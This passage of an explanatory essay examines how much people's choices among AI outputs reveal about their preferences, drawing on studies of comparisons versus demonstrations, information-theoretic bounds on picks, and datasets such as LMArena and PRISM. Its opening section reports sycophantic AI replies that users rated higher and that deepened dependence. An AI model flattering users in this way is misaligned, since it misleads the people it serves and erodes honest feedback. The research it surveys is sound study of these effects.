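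### Is liking agreement a mistake?

When people vote for an agreeable answer, they may really want agreement rather than be making an error of judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considering hypothetical conflicts with other people rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 0.6 points higher than that of other replies, and said they were more likely to use the AI again. The sycophantic replies also left them surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

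In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each person one of four assistants, all based on the same OpenAI model. One had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In separate tests in which simulated users pressed for wrong answers, this assistant was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the same model without special instructions. Yet people found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Those who used it for feedback on their emails produced emails about as good as everyone else's.

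These ratings don't prove that people mistook false answers for true ones. Some participants were discussing questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Participants may have noticed that the accurate assistant was more reliable and still preferred a pleasanter one, or they may have wanted accuracy and failed to recognise it.

Someone who wants to hear the truth but can't identify it can make exactly the same choices as someone who would rather hear agreement, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Choosing from a list rules out the explanation that the person couldn't have made anything better, but not the explanation that they couldn't tell which option was true.

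### When is judging easier than making?

Even so, people who make mistakes when judging something might make far more when producing it. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to steer through a simple grid and to compare routes that someone else had taken. The participants compared routes almost perfectly but steered much less reliably. However, the researchers had deliberately made the steering hard to control, so the experiment illustrates the gap between judging and producing more than it tests how common that gap is.

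Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were equally reliable at both tasks. The software learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations when the people were very unreliable, and more from demonstrations when they were highly reliable. A careless demonstrator can do many things that reveal nothing, which a well-chosen pair of routes can leave out. But the software chose the most informative pairs it could find. An AI system that offers an engineer eight bridge designs is normally meant to produce something the engineer will like, so the engineer's choice among them may reveal less.

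Some qualities of an answer are harder to judge than others. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared AI answers based on web searches. In a sample of these conversations, citing irrelevant pages was associated with winning votes almost as strongly as citing pages that supported the answer. Voters would have had to open and read the pages to tell the difference.

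People judge answers better when they can spot the fault without opening a source. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges marked research answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the list of references. The same judges preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources but fewer in total.

Expertise probably helps too. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected over 20,000 votes on answers about scientific literature. They recruited researchers as voters because they thought the general public lacked the necessary knowledge. These voters preferred fewer and more varied citations, whereas the public voters in Search Arena preferred more citations. The two sites differ in their questions and in how they present answers, so expertise may not fully explain the difference in preferences.

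For bridges, this suggests that choosing reveals some goals well and others poorly. An engineer can see at once whether a deck twists, but it is much harder to see whether it will stand up in a storm. An engineer who can't design a stable twisting deck may not notice that the AI system's design would fall down. They could check by running a simulation or asking a colleague, which is still easier than inventing the design. If they don't, their choice may show that they like twisting decks but reveal very little about how much they care about safety.

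### What would unlimited data leave open?

More data would reduce random errors, but some uncertainty would remain even with infinite data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much uncertainty would remain for several kinds of evidence. It covers people who take a series of actions, each of which may have more than one possible result.

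Unlimited demonstrations by a perfect expert reveal which actions are best, but not how much better they are. An imperfect demonstrator reveals more if their mistakes follow a formula like the one above, because they then make serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. Even then, two kinds of uncertainty remain. First, the person might get a reward for reaching some stage and lose it later. An engineer who felt proud on finishing the piers, and lost that pride on starting the deck, would build the same way as one who never felt it.

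The other uncertainty matters more for a later solver. Demonstrations reveal only the average value of an action over its possible results. Suppose a type of deck is steady nine times out of ten and sways otherwise. One engineer values a steady deck at 10 and a swaying one at −40, and another values them at 6 and −4. The average is 5 for both, so both will use the deck equally often. If a new material made the deck sway half the time, the average would fall to −15 for the first engineer and 1 for the second. A solver trained only on their past designs couldn't tell whether to recommend the new material.

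Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a system learns from demonstrations in one setting and acts in another, what it learned puts essentially no limit on the values it might assign wherever an action's chances of leading to each result differ between the two settings. The proof assumes that people can care about an action's result as well as the action itself, which seems right for bridges.

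Unlimited comparisons can reveal more about what people want than imperfect demonstrations can. Suppose people's mistakes follow the formula exactly, and the observer sees how often they prefer each possible course of events, or part of one, to every other. These frequencies would determine the value of everything that could actually happen. If people compare only complete courses of events, some uncertainty about rewards along the way remains, but less than with imperfect demonstrations. An engineer choosing between finished bridges is closer to this second case.

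The advantage of comparisons depends on people making mistakes. If someone always picks a twisting deck over an arch, and an arch over a beam, an observer learns only the order of their preferences and can't tell whether they would take a guaranteed arch over a coin toss between a twisting deck and a beam. But if they pick the twisting deck over the arch 73% of the time, and the arch over the beam 95% of the time, the formula implies that the difference in value between the arch and the beam is about three times that between the twisting deck and the arch, so they should take the arch. If the two percentages were swapped, they should take the coin toss.

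When results are uncertain, comparisons without mistakes can therefore leave the best action unknown, even though a perfect expert's demonstrations would reveal it. But when mistakes follow the formula, comparisons leave less uncertainty than demonstrations do, so neither kind of evidence is always better.

This ranking is hard to apply directly to adoption. The proofs assume every demonstrator can take every available action, so they leave out engineers who can't draw a twisting deck. That kind of inability is the main reason to expect choices to reveal more. The proofs also require people to make the same comparisons repeatedly, while an engineer usually picks a bridge once, from whatever the AI system offered. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's mistakes rarely follow the formula exactly. If most engineers trust a confident safety report more than they should, a million more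 picks would only strengthen a later solver's mistaken inference that they prefer bridges that come with one.

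## How much information does one choice carry?

An engineer usually picks a bridge design once, so it matters how much an observer can learn from a single pick. A pick from k options carries at most log2(k) bits, the number of times an observer would have to halve the list to get down to one option. A pick from eight proposals therefore carries at most three bits, or three yes-or-no answers, and doubling the number of proposals raises the limit by only one bit.

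Most picks carry less information than the limit of log2(k) bits, where k is the number of options. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) calculate the information in an answer as the observer's uncertainty about which option the person will pick, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the person's goals exactly. The first quantity reaches log2(k) only when every option seems equally likely, and the second is zero only if the person's goals fully determine the pick.

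Suppose all eight bridges are identical. The observer can't guess which one the engineer will pick, so the starting uncertainty is three bits. Knowing the engineer's goals wouldn't help predict the pick, so all three bits remain and the pick reveals nothing about those goals. An older method of choosing questions for robots to ask didn't account for this remaining uncertainty, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gave a set of identical options the highest possible score. They also describe a self-driving car that asks a passenger whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour. If the right speed could be anything from 20 to 30, the question divides the range in half, but no passenger could tell the two speeds apart.

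Making something involves many decisions. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that someone who steers a robot shows what they would do at every moment, while someone who compares two finished routes gives only one answer. If each word on a 500-word page were likewise a choice between two equally likely words, the page would carry 500 bits. A pick from eight options carries at most 3 bits, so it would take about 167 picks to match the page. But most of the page's bits would concern grammar, the subject and what the writer knew. To compare writing with picking, we should count only the bits about what the person wants.

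### Where new information can come in

Suppose an AI system has learned from a large collection of bridge designs, and an observer has the same collection. If the system proposes a bridge that nobody has ever drawn, the observer still learns nothing new about people from it. The system computed the bridge from the designs, the prompt and some random numbers, and the random numbers have nothing to do with what anyone wants.

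This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Processing data can preserve or lose information about the source of the data, but can't add any. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to AI systems that train on AI outputs. If X is what people want, D is the training data and Y is an output that the system computes from D alone, then

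I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; D)

where I stands for mutual information. If a person then makes a pick, S, the total becomes

I(X; D, S) = I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information the pick adds for an observer who already has the training data. Prompts and edits can add information too. Random variation in the outputs adds none by itself, but it gives people different things to choose between.

Li and colleagues had a model guess a user's requirements from the conversation and judge whether answers met them. They then repeatedly trained the model on its own earlier judgements, without any outside information. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected nearly all.

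Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) proved a similar result for statistics in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*. If a statistician surveys 100 engineers and has a computer generate 10,000 artificial answers based on theirs, the artificial answers add nothing to what the 100 real ones revealed about engineers in general. Dale and colleagues contrast the artificial answers with votes on Chatbot Arena, which provide new information.

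The argument has two limits. First, an unselected output adds nothing only for an observer who already has all the data behind it, including any human ratings the developer used in training. An observer without that data could learn about people from the output, though never more than the data and the prompt contained. Second, the inequality does not measure the effort needed to extract information. An AI system can state in one sentence something about people that a later solver would otherwise have to piece together from thousands of pages.

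The amount of information a prompt contributes varies a great deal. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares how probable a text is for a language model with and without the prompt. If the prompt makes the text about a thousand times more probable, it has contributed about ten bits. The human share is this contribution divided by the total information in the text. The share was highest when the model polished a finished text, lower when it worked from a summary, lower still from a title, and lowest from just a subject. Someone who generates eight poems and publishes one also contributes up to three bits by choosing, but this measure would not count them.

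Editing an output can carry more information than picking one, because the person also decides what replaces the words they remove. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), sixteen people wrote emails to show a model how they wanted it to write. They could start from GPT-4 drafts, and often changed nearly half of the text.

### The engineer's goal in bits

Suppose an engineer values either low cost or durability, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. The observer is then uncertain by exactly one bit. In general, an observer who gives one of two possibilities a probability of p is uncertain by

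H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The information in a design or a pick is the average amount by which it reduces the observer's uncertainty. A pick between two options carries 1 bit if the observer considers both equally likely, 0.47 bits if the observer is 90% sure which one the person will choose, and zero if the observer is certain.

| What the observer sees | Information about the goal |
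|---|---|
| A bridge the engineer designed alone | 0.17 bits |
| A pick between one cheap bridge and one durable one | 0.53 bits |
| A pick between two proposals, each with a 10% chance of being durable | 0.10 bits |
| Only the winner of that last pick | 0.05 bits |

**Designing alone.** Suppose the engineer makes a durable bridge 30% of the time when they value durability, and never when they value low cost. All other bridges are cheap. The observer sees a durable bridge 15% of the time (half of 30%), which reveals the goal for certain and gains them 1 bit. They see a cheap bridge the other 85% of the time, 50% because the engineer wanted it cheap and 35% because the engineer wanted it durable and failed. After seeing a cheap bridge, the observer is 59% sure (50/85) that the engineer values low cost. That leaves 0.98 bits of uncertainty, so they gain only 0.02 bits. The average gain is 0.15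 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.02, or about 0.17 bits.

Now suppose an AI system offers one cheap bridge and one durable one, and 90% of the time the engineer picks the kind they value. Whichever they pick, the observer becomes 90% sure of the goal. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the pick carries 0.53 bits, about three times as much as the engineer's own design.

Suppose instead that each proposal independently has a 10% chance of being durable. The chance that the first is durable and the second cheap is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, and the chance of the reverse is also 9%, so the two proposals differ 18% of the time. When they don't differ, the pick carries no information about this goal. On average, a pick therefore carries 0.18 × 0.53, or about 0.10 bits, which is less than the engineer's own design carries.

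**The observer now sees only the published bridge**, not the one the engineer rejected. Both proposals are durable 1% of the time, and exactly one is durable 18% of the time. An engineer who values durability therefore publishes a durable bridge 1% + 18% × 90% = 17.2% of the time, and one who values low cost does so 1% + 18% × 10% = 2.8% of the time. A durable bridge makes the observer 86% sure that the engineer values durability, a gain of 0.42 bits, but the observer sees one only 10% of the time. A cheap bridge makes the observer 54% sure that the engineer values low cost, a gain of less than 0.005 bits. The average gain is about 0.05 bits, unless the observer can work out what the rejected bridge was like.

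These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. With four proposals instead of two, both kinds of bridge appear 34% of the time, and a pick carries 0.18 bits if the observer sees the whole set. With eight, a pick carries 0.30 bits, or 0.20 if the observer sees only the winner, which is still slightly more than the engineer's own design carries. These figures assume that the proposals vary independently, but proposals from one AI system tend to resemble each other. A more skilled engineer, who succeeded in making a durable bridge 75% of the time, would reveal 0.55 bits by designing alone, about as much as by making the best kind of pick.

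How much a choice adds also depends on what the observer already knows. If the engineer's writing has already made the observer 90% sure of the goal, a choice between one bridge of each kind adds only 0.21 bits instead of 0.53. The engineer's own design would also add less.

The example covers only one goal, durability. A bridge the engineer designed alone might also reveal what they think about handrails, materials, views of the river and dozens of other things. When the engineer picks between two proposals, the AI system has already settled most of these, and the pick carries at most one bit about all of them together. The engineer's own design could therefore reveal more in total, even when the pick reveals more about durability.

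### Careless people and irrelevant comparisons

Ghosal and colleagues used a simple model to explain why comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, even when people are equally unreliable at both. In the model, a person could care about any of N matters but is for or against only one. Each matter has two extreme options, which the person would love or hate, and a larger number of mild ones.

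An unreliable demonstrator often chooses one of the many mild options, which reveal less than the extremes. A comparison can leave those out and offer just the two extremes, but the observer has to guess which concern to ask about. With N equally likely concerns, the observer has a 1 in N chance of guessing right. If the guess is wrong, the person is indifferent and picks at random. For example, if cost versus durability were one of five equally likely concerns, the 0.53 bits from the engineer's pick would fall to 0.11.

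When there was only one matter to ask about, comparisons were always more informative than demonstrations. With several, the result could depend on the rationality coefficient, β. In the case Ghosal and colleagues plotted, comparisons were more informative when β was below about 1, and demonstrations were more informative above that.

Irrelevant comparisons were also a problem in a simulation in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Software had to learn what a simulated teacher wanted in a maze where avoiding lava mattered most. Two routes picked at random rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so many comparisons revealed little. The software learned more from seeing when the teacher pressed an emergency stop, often just before the lava.

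A robot can avoid this by choosing its questions carefully. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) picks the pair of options whose comparison should give the most mutual information, which favors pairs that differ in whatever the robot is still unsure about. By contrast, an AI system that aims to please the engineer may offer eight durable bridges if it has learned that engineers like them.

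Even a relevant comparison reveals little if the person barely looks at the options. If the engineer picks the kind of bridge they value 60% of the time rather than 90%, one pick between a bridge of that kind and one of another kind carries about 0.03 bits, and an observer would need about 18 such picks to match one at 90%. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proved that when attention is low, the information in a choice falls with the square of attention, so halving attention leaves about a quarter of the information. More picks can't make up for this if people never notice the difference.

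Observers also can't tell from an even split of picks whether two options are equally good or people missed an important difference. Xing shows that this can distort a ranking even when most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose bridge A is better than B, and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is obvious. The usual way of turning picks into scores works much like goal difference in football. If A beats B and C by one goal each, and B beats C by five, A wins both its matches but finishes with a goal difference of +2, while B has +4 and ranks first.

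Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and found more than chance would explain. But scoring each chatbot on a single scale lost only about 0.001 bits per vote after allowing for chance. The votes also came from many people asking different questions, which could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

Overestimating β can make even an informative pick useless to the observer. Suppose the engineer picks the bridge they value 90% of the time, but the observer assumes 99%. One time in ten, the observer will give the engineer's true goal a probability of only 1%. A standard score for beliefs is the logarithm of the probability they give to the truth. By this score, the observer gains 0.32 bits on average, instead of the 0.53 they would gain from correctly assuming 90%. An observer who assumes 99.9% gains almost nothing, and one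 who assumes 99.99% would do better to ignore the pick. In the choice formula, assuming 99.9% instead of 90% means overestimating β about threefold.

Underestimating β does less harm. An observer who assumes 70% still gains 0.36 bits, and any assumption between 50% and 90% is better than ignoring the pick. Ghosal and colleagues proved that if people never make mistakes, their true goals remain among the best explanations of what they do, however low the observer sets β. The assumed β also affects which questions people are asked. When simulated people were much better at comparing than demonstrating, wrong values of β led the software to select worse questions and infer less about people's goals.

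### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

An observer can benefit from having both people's own work and their choices, because the two reveal different things. Bıyık and colleagues found that demonstrations gave robots a rough estimate of what people wanted, and well-chosen comparisons refined it. In three simulated tasks, software learned about as much from one demonstration followed by ten questions as it did from 20 to 35 questions alone.

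They also proved that starting with demonstrations is at least as good as starting with comparisons, provided the robot chooses its questions to gain the most information. A demonstration carries the same information whenever it comes, but the robot can ask better questions once it has seen one. In public training data, human designs and writing also came first and picks among AI outputs came later, but nobody chose those outputs to fill gaps in the earlier data.

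More demonstrations didn't always help. In a simulated task with a robot arm, where good demonstrations were hard to give, three led to slower learning than one. Bıyık and colleagues then asked fifteen people to teach a real arm to reach a target without hitting a block. One version learned from five demonstrations, and the other from one demonstration and fifteen comparisons. The participants thought the second version did the task better. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and in several cases the first version gave so much weight to avoiding the block that it made no attempt to reach the target.

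When people demonstrate well, a few demonstrations can carry as much information as many choices. Larian and colleagues simulated a teacher who made no mistakes and could give either five demonstrations or five comparisons. The demonstrations ruled out more possible goals, because each one showed that one route was better than many others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more, because they could also rank routes that a perfect teacher would never take.

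An experiment in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* found a much larger gap. One of the researchers wrote four emails and also made 500 picks between pairs of texts by an ordinary language model. Training on the 500 picks worked far less well than training on the four emails. The texts were so unlike the researcher's own writing that picking the better one revealed almost nothing about the desired style. Even when the texts came from a model already trained on the emails, matching the results of training on the emails would have taken more than 500 picks.

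Part of the emails' advantage came from the training method, which treated each email as better than many of the model's own attempts, turning four examples into many comparisons. The experiment also involved only one person, who could already write the emails they wanted, whereas an engineer who can't design a twisting deck has no examples to give.

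## What do records of people's choices among AI outputs show?

As the researcher's 500 picks showed, what people's choices reveal depends partly on what the AI systems offered them.

### What could people choose from?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared what people want from chatbots with what chatbots usually offer. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in samples meant to represent the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, one for each end of a scale of values and one balanced between the two. The fourth was a language model's ordinary answer.

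Most of the requests concerned two scales that political scientists drew from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular and rational ones. For example, if someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, a chatbot could wish them strength from their faith or remind them that healing takes time. The other scale runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

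People's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but in every country a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to score the answers on the same scales. In English, almost all the models' answers scored as secular and self-expressive, and their scores matched only 41% of people's scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

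To get the 41%, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is a share of people, not of answers they liked. Someone far more secular than any of the models would still count as a match, so the figure may be too high.

The choice formula shows why the lack of variety matters. Suppose an AI system proposes eight bridges, all of them steel, and the engineer's feelings about steel add the same amount, s, to the value of each. Let d(c) be the value of everything else about bridge c. Then

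exp(β·(s + d(c))) = exp(β·s) × exp(β·d(c))

The factor exp(β·s) is the same for all eight bridges, so it cancels when we divide by the total to get the chance of each pick. An engineer who loves steel and one who hates it will choose the same way, so more picks from all-steel sets wouldn't reveal the difference.

This assumes that the engineer has to pick a bridge. An engineer who hates steel is more likely to reject all eight, so rejecting them reveals something about the engineer's preferences. Visitors to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) can mark both answers as bad, and did so in 15% of the 128,317 votes that Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) examined in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. But such a vote doesn't show which of the answers' shared faults the visitor minded.

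Developers usually collect choices by having one or more models answer the same request several times. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional one, and 30% included one that favoured survival values. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably help. They then asked a model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The figures rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction named neither.

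This also affected what models could learn from people's choices. Standard training methods worked poorly for teaching a model any of the four kinds of values from choices among ordinary answers, even when the answers came from 21 different models. They worked much better when the answers came from one model and were deliberately varied.

The models could write traditional answers when asked for variety, so they had evidently learned about traditional values, but they didn't produce such answers by default. People's picks among ordinary AI outputs could therefore reveal less about these values than the human-written text the models were trained on already does. Outside a survey, people can ask for what they want, such as a prayer for a grieving believer or a timber bridge for an engineer, but then the request reveals the preference before anyone picks an output.

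### Refusals, formatting and jokes

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences, which a dataset could detect because the options differ in the relevant respect, from expressed preferences, which show up in people's choices. If many of the sets offer both steel and timber bridges, a preference between the materials is measurable. It is expressed only if engineers tend to pick one material over the other.

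Most earlier research tested for particular preferences, such as a liking for long answers. Movva and colleagues wanted a method that could find preferences nobody had thought to look for. It has three steps:

1. A language model converts each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives the difference between the two answers in a pair. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then learns to describe these differences using 32 recurring features, with about four features for each pair.
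2. Another language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". To check a description, the researchers have a model apply it to 300 other pairs, and they drop the feature if the results don't match the network's. The remaining features are the dataset's measurable preferences, and finding them doesn't require knowing which answers people chose.
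3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. This gives the expressed preferences.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. One was a newer version of the Stanford collection of Reddit votes, in which people wrote the options. The other six contained AI outputs: LMArena; Community Alignment (233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected using deliberately varied answers); HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices); PRISM, in which 1,500 people from around the world rated chatbots' answers; PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety; and a mixture that developers used to train the Tulu 3 model. The researchers left out questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems.

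These are some of the effects they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives firm opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
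| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 |

The refusals that LMArena visitors voted against were mostly refusals of harmful requests. When one chatbot refused and the other complied, visitors overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. Some may only have been testing what a chatbot would do, but the votes still affected a model trained on them. On a standard safety test where guessing would score 25%, a reward model trained on LMArena votes scored 8.9%. After the researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases, the score rose to 46.2%.

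The result for sustainability shows that an expressed preference can mislead. Three quarters of the people in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so they are unlikely to strongly dislike protecting the environment. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. People seem to have disliked answers that went off topic. A later solver trained on these choices could wrongly learn to avoid environmentally friendly designs when asked for a bridge.

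A choice can have several explanations when the options differ in several ways at once. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice fits a preference for names that come early in the alphabet as well as it fits a preference for small classes, though most of us would guess the latter. Their method shows people, in plain language, what a model has inferred from each choice and lets them correct it. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these corrections could improve predictions of the same people's other choices, so a few words about a choice can supply information that the choice itself lacks.

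Votes on LMArena also reflect accuracy, which Movva and colleagues' method would largely miss. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 and found that accuracy affected votes more than any other quality they measured. They estimated that an average visitor would prefer an answer scoring 7 to an otherwise similar one scoring 3 about 73% of the time, but a perfect answer to one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. A considerably longer answer would win 60% of the time. The votes show that people want accurate answers but often miss or disregard smaller errors, as the research on raters' mistakes would suggest.

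### Do people choose differently when a machine wrote the options?

Movva and colleagues compared five of the datasets by having a language model look for the same features in 10,000 examples from each. Preferences on Reddit and LMArena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes, for instance, helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was popular on LMArena, but it was what people in PRISM disliked most. This is some evidence that choosing among AI outputs doesn't bring out something that votes on human writing miss, because if it did, the choices in the AI datasets might resemble one another and differ from Reddit's.

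Records of people's choices among AI outputs can differ more from one another than from votes on human writing. Who is choosing, and in what setting, seems to matter at least as much as whether a person or a machine wrote the options.

The Reddit votes were also the easiest to predict. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, a reward model trained on Reddit votes scored 0.83, compared with 0.72 for one trained on LMArena votes. This doesn't establish that votes on human writing are clearer evidence of what people want, because Movva and colleagues kept only Reddit pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. A Reddit score also combines many people's votes, while an LMArena vote is one person's.

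Other differences between the datasets also make them harder to compare. Reddit users mostly vote on answers to somebody else's question, on a forum with its own customs, while LMArena's visitors ask the question themselves and compare two anonymous answers. The people in PRISM were crowdworkers, and many of their conversations were about their values or a controversial topic. The answers also differ, because someone on Reddit can describe how they fixed their own leaking roof, which a chatbot can't truthfully do, and chatbots sometimes refuse requests, which people on a forum seldom do.

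It helps to show human and AI writing to the same people, as Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) did in *LiteraryTaste*. They paid 60 people to each read 100 pairs of short literary passages and choose the one they preferred in each pair. Of the 2,000 pairs in the dataset, 1,400 contained only human writing, from sources such as old novels, modern fiction and an online writing forum. The other 600 paired a human passage with one written by a language model. In these mixed pairs, only six of the 60 readers chose the human passage more often than the AI one.

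Which outputs people choose can depend on their training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in the arts and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages written by people with passages written by AI systems given instructions and examples. The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, by odds of at least six to one, while the others preferred the AI writing for its quality. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the others did. An AI system later trained on one group's choices would therefore learn nearly the opposite of what it would learn from the other group's.

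LiteraryTaste could help show whether someone's choices between human passages predict their choices between human and AI ones. If they do, choosing among AI outputs may reveal little more about people than choosing among human passages. But Chung and colleagues combined all the pairs when they reported how well models predicted readers' choices, so their results don't answer this question.

### How much do a few picks reveal about one person?

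The readers in LiteraryTaste had very different tastes. Agreement among three readers who judged the same pairs averaged 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader on 90 of that reader's choices, and these models predicted 75.8% of the remaining choices. A model trained on the majority's choices predicted 67.7% of the majority's other choices. This looks like good evidence that a person's choices reveal something distinctive about them.

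However, the comparison favours the personal models. Chung and colleagues tested each model ten times during training and reported its best result. Each test of a personal model used only about ten choices, so luck could make a large difference. If a model guessed at random in ten independent tests of ten choices each, its best score would average 74%. The real tests weren't independent, because a model changes gradually as it trains, so the true effect was probably smaller. But a simpler method that didn't select its best result predicted only about 62% of each reader's choices.

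The majority's choices were easier to predict without any data from the readers. When asked which passage people would prefer, o4-mini, a commercial language model, did about as well as the model trained on the majority's choices. It had presumably learned common tastes from human writing, earlier human feedback or both.

PRISM has more participants but fewer choices from each. Before the conversations, each participant rated how much they valued seven qualities, such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. They then typed a message, and up to four of the 21 chatbots answered it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 of these answers.

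The participants' priorities were weakly linked to measurable features of the answers they liked. For example, people who said factual accuracy was especially important to them didn't reliably give higher ratings to answers with more numbers and names. The average link across all seven qualities was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the trouble was that counting numbers and names is a crude way to measure accuracy. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of which chatbots were accurate, creative and so on, the link rose to 0.93 points. People who valued a quality did tend to prefer chatbots that others considered good at it. They also favored features that weren't in the survey, especially length. Noticeably longer answers scored about 5.6 points higher, even though the chatbots were instructed to be brief.

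People's more specific comments were a better guide to their choices. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations favored long answers less. A specific complaint about an earlier output probably tells us more about what someone will choose than a general statement of what they want, which may tell us little.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A general model, which used no information about the participant, was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful kinds of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11 points.

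The personal information that gave the 0.13-point gain included participants' written feedback on their other conversations. Estimating from each participant's ratings how much they valued different features made no detectable difference. In this dataset, people's written feedback was at least as useful as their ratings, though the gain was tiny.

The participants had lasting differences in taste, but they typically had only six conversations, too few to show what each person liked. When Chen and colleagues estimated a participant's tastes separately from each half of that person's conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated.

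LMArena votes suggest a similar spread of tastes. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that 9% of visitors prefer shorter answers. The variation that Chen and colleagues found implies about the same share if it follows a bell curve. People are more evenly divided on some other features. The average LMArena visitor slightly prefers an answer with a table, but an estimated 42% prefer one without.

Fradkin and colleagues also calculated how useful it would be to know each person's tastes exactly. They imagined a company that could choose among answers from ten models. If the company knew only the request, people would prefer its choice to the best single model's answer 54% of the time. If it also knew the person's tastes, the figure would rise to 65%. In their simulation, observing 40 of a person's picks gave 58% of the benefit of knowing their tastes exactly.

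These figures probably make individual picks look more revealing than they are. The simulated people had fixed tastes, drawn from an estimate of how much people's tastes vary. The researchers made that estimate by treating each LMArena vote as if it came from a different person, so they couldn't distinguish a lasting difference between two people from one person wanting a table on Monday and a short paragraph on Tuesday.

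In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation with real people. Two years after the original PRISM study, they brought back 530 participants from 52 countries and had each of them talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. Another was the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third also learned from the participant's own ratings. The last was a Llama model given a written description of the participant.

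When participants compared the chatbots' first answers, they chose the individually trained one 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the ordinary one 22.0%, and the one with the written description 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the individually trained chatbot 5.8 points above the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the one trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points above it. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general liked.

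Both chatbots trained on ratings beat the one that used a written description, but this doesn't establish that ratings reveal more about people. The chatbot with the description also gave the shortest answers, and participants tended to choose longer ones. After Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, they could no longer detect its disadvantage in choices and rankings. Some of the descriptions also drew on the participant's earlier ratings, so the comparison didn't fully separate the two sources of information.

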